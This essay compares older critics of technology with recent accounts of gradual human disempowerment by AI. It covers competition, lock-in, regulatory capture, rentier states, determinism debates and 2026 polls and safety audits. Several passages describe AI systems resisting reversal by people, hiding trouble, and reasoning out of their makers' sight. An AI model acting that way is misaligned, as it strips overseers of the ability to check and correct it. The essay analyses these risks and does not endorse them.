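*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism and summarises his argument about competition. It also cites a 2024 article he co-wrote on competition between states, but not Ellul, Mumford or Winner. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't mention any of the three either, though Dafoe had discussed Winner in 2015. Critch lists his predecessors at some length, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the blogger Scott Alexander and Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, but he leaves out Ellul, Mumford and Winner. Christiano remarked that none of his concerns was novel, without saying who had raised them before.

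Dafoe is therefore the only documented link between this writing and the older debate. Some of the other writers may have read Winner or picked up his ideas second hand, or they may have reached similar conclusions on their own, as Bell and Gray did with the telephone.

Other critics of AI do cite the older authors. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) uses Mumford and Ellul to criticise software that writes doctors' notes, and *Normativity and Productivism* (2026) applies Ellul's idea of technique to sign-language translation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on Ivan Illich, an Austrian critic of industrial society who distinguished tools that people control from tools that make them dependent. The paper accepts AI as a specialised tool but not as an agent that makes decisions for people.

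### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Older account | Account of AI | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by competition | Dafoe: groups that refuse a powerful technology lose to rivals | Critch, Kulveit and colleagues: companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind | Documented for Kulveit and colleagues |
| Lock-in | Arthur: past adoption makes alternatives too costly | Critch: people depend on automated companies and cannot shut them down | Parallel |
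| Ends narrowed to what is measured | Winner: teachers drop what the test leaves out | Christiano: AI finds the easiest way to improve the measure | Parallel |
| Capture of regulators | Winner: railways and power companies influence their overseers | Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues: companies use AI profits to influence the state | Parallel |
| Concealed complexity | Winner: computers hide connections that clerks once handled | Kulveit and colleagues: markets and laws become too complex for people to follow | Parallel |
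| Dependence on human parts | Mumford: rulers fail when enough people refuse to obey | Kulveit and colleagues: rulers who do not need people can ignore them | Parallel, with a new step |

The accounts of AI rely mainly on competition to explain why companies would remove people, so their arguments depend heavily on how large an advantage a company gains by doing so. A bank can probably afford to keep a human reviewer who adds 1 per cent to its lending costs, but it cannot keep one who takes ten seconds to approve each trade in a market where prices change in milliseconds. Kulveit and colleagues expect the disadvantage of keeping people to become large in almost every industry, but they do not estimate it for any of them.

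Lock-in is stronger in these accounts than in Arthur's model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes businesses that need more AI to keep pace with other businesses run by AI, which is close to Ellul's self-augmentation. It compares the result to a power grid that people depend on too much to switch off. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that most of those doing the world's work would by then be AI systems that did not want people to reverse the change. Neither Arthur's adopters nor the Skolt herders who switched from skis to snowmobiles faced resistance from the technology itself, and AI would add this obstacle only if AI systems have aims of their own.

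Christiano's account of measurement is simpler than Winner's because it does not require anyone's values to change. A police chief can still want less crime while the software reduces only the number of crimes reported. The argument about regulatory capture has changed least. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes, an example Winner could have used in 1977.

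Concealed complexity may become much worse. At least some engineers knew about the faults in the Post Office's accounting software, but in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. If AI models also began solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, their makers would have less to check.

### Manufactured needs and useful crises

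Two of Winner's patterns barely appear in accounts of AI. The first is the creation of needs, as when power companies gave medals to all-electric houses. Kulveit and colleagues mention advertising among the ways companies influence culture, and they describe network effects, in which a person who avoids AI loses touch with others who use it. But they explain the demand for AI mainly by its usefulness. For example, people want affection and patience, and an AI companion can supply both without limit.

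This omission makes the process look harder to stop than it may be. If AI companies create part of the demand for their products, governments can reduce that demand by changing how the companies earn money. California's regulators did this with power companies in 1982, and a similar rule might stop an AI company from earning more when a lonely customer talks to its chatbot for longer.

Critch comes closer to Mumford's magnificent bribe. In his fastest story, automated organisations give people free houses, and give many existing homeowners free cars and yachts to dissuade them from supporting regulation. This bribe is deliberate, whereas Mumford's did not have to be.

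The other neglected pattern is the crisis that benefits whoever announces it. In Christiano's account, AI systems mostly hide trouble, as when the police create a false sense of security. The US Air Force did the reverse when it overstated the Soviet missile threat. Kulveit and colleagues write that states will adopt AI because their rivals do, but do not ask who tells a government what its rivals are doing. A company that sells AI to a defence ministry has a reason to overstate a foreign competitor's progress, and the minister may be unable to check. Two states could then race because of false reports, and honest inspectors might be enough to stop them.

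The same suspicion can apply to organisations that raise money by warning about AI. As Winner saw, such warnings need not be lies, and a group that benefits from one may still be right. But because the group benefits, governments need estimates from someone who gains nothing either way.

### Why institutions needed people

Ellul and Winner described at length how people lose control of large institutions, but they said little about why people had any control in the first place. Mumford came closest to explaining this, because the rulers he described needed a great many people to obey them, and he thought automation might remove that need. But he did not explain how needing people's obedience had made governments build schools or extend the vote.

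Kulveit and colleagues supply this step, drawing on Tilly's history of European states. Rulers had to get money and soldiers from their subjects, so subjects who could withhold them could bargain. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated conscripts had reasons to pay for education and grant political rights. By contrast, rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and take less notice of everyone else.

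Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers strike for a year or emigrate, it loses $8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. After automation it collects $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate now, it loses $1 billion, or half of 1 per cent. The government could spend twice as much on its citizens as before, but it would lose much less revenue if it treated them badly and they stopped working or left.

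Rulers have also needed soldiers, who can refuse an order, as they did during the Soviet coup of 1991. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an automated force would not refuse. It could also watch a whole population and break up protests before they grew.

A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objected that rulers had always needed the labour of the masses but had usually treated them badly, and that ordinary people gained influence only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile. Kulveit answered that one kind of power can generally be converted into another, so a state with enough oil money can hire mercenaries. The objection still shows that being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold their work. Medieval lords needed their serfs, but serfs could not legally leave and found it hard to organise.

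The evidence from oil is also less clear than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross, another political scientist, argues that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy that taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that good institutions can survive for decades after a government finds another source of money. But no oil state has stopped needing officials, police and soldiers, so Norway's example does not show whether good institutions would survive that as well.

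### Developers who say the future is settled

Some AI developers accept much of this account of competition and welcome the result. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, they write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put up barriers.

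They rely partly on simultaneous invention, as Ogburn and Thomas did. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Their other evidence, from a civilisation that developed separately, is better because Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry books. When the Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. But two societies can invent the same thing without using it in the same way. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small animal figures but never built carts, probably in part because they had no animals to pull them.

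Barnett and colleagues discuss several apparent exceptions. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were available, and that nobody has cloned people because cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. Their remaining claim is that people cannot forgo a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. This is plausible, and Dafoe had made much the same argument, but it is much narrower than their title suggests because it does not settle who will own the machines or how fast they will arrive. They accept that governments can cause delays. Delay matters because a country can change its taxes and schools while it automates its jobs over forty years, but probably not over four.

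Kulveit replied that their argument "completely denies agency" and ignores the possibility that people will learn to coordinate on a larger scale. He described a race between people who are building tools for coordination and people who are making human labour worthless. Another commenter asked what these tools were and how they could arrive in time, a fair question because Kulveit's post did not describe any. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up helpful technologies relative to harmful ones.

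Barnett answered Kulveit that he objects to AI systems taking power by force but not to people handing it over through law and trade. He expects automation to create enough wealth for governments, charities, families and investments to support everyone easily. Clark Kerr and Ellul had disagreed in much the same way about industrial society. But Barnett and Kulveit also disagree on a factual question, whether governments and owners will keep sharing the wealth when they no longer need most people. Barnett's forecast assumes they will, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt it.

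### Jedlička's charge of determinism

In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička accuses *Gradual Disempowerment* of technological determinism. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as a set of interacting systems and leave out people who organise and fight back. He predicts conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social insurance and stricter rules.

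He argues that fear of advanced AI could change its development before it arrives. If enough voters believe that AI will make them powerless, they may elect governments that restrict it, which would help prevent the outcome they fear. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He admits that he cannot say when one might happen, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was meant to remove.

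The charge of determinism is partly right, because Kulveit and colleagues treat AI as the main cause of the changes they predict, but they do not claim that it develops by its own laws. In their account, managers and ministers choose AI because they fear their competitors, and people can still intervene. This is close to the weak version of the autonomous technology thesis, in which people's choices together produce an outcome none of them intended.

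The best reply to Jedlička's point about missing corrective feedback is that the whole paper by Kulveit and colleagues is about how such feedback, including strikes, elections and soldiers who disobey, could stop working. The other accounts include opposition too. Christiano predicts that populist movements will push for reform and that some states will "put on the brakes" and then fall behind. In one of Critch's versions, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies until countries with looser rules attract the business. Kulveit and colleagues consider taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. They expect both to work only for a time, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it.

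Jedlička is right, though, that the opposition always loses in these accounts, usually within a sentence or two. None of them states how strong the opposition would have to be to win. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains more generally that writers on such risks seldom set out the steps between today's systems and a catastrophe. Without those steps, it is hard to tell when a strike or a law would come too late.

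One of Jedlička's own examples shows why timing matters. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use it. Their success supports Jedlička, because organised people changed how an industry could use the technology, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because the writers won while the studios still needed them.

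### Public resistance and government action in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly in February 2026, while only 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly. According to YouGov (2026), 71 per cent of Democrats, 59 per cent of independents and 66 per cent of Republicans thought it was advancing too quickly in early summer, so a politician from either party could campaign on this view.

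Yet disapproval alone did not keep people from adopting AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and that about a quarter of adults used chatbots every day. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was rising while opinions grew worse. Like the parents who installed the messaging app, some users may feel that they would lose too much by staying out. Others may find chatbots useful and still worry about what AI will do to the country.

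Opposition was stronger where people could see what AI would cost them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. Residents near airports had reacted similarly to the noise of supersonic aircraft. Jedlička expects this kind of corrective feedback, but here people are reacting to electricity prices. Losing influence over the economy doesn't show up on a monthly bill, so people may block data centres without addressing what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

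In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House had agreed deadlines with the companies. By the end of the year, each company has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

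The accord is evidence against the picture of a passive society. All six companies accept the same duties at the same time, an approach Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended, so none falls behind the other five by hiring an auditor. But without a penalty, a company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to comply once the duties become expensive. The auditors will also look for unsafe models, and so for risks of accidents and misuse rather than structural risks. A bank could still replace all its loan officers with a model that had passed every audit, and a government could do the same with its tax inspectors.
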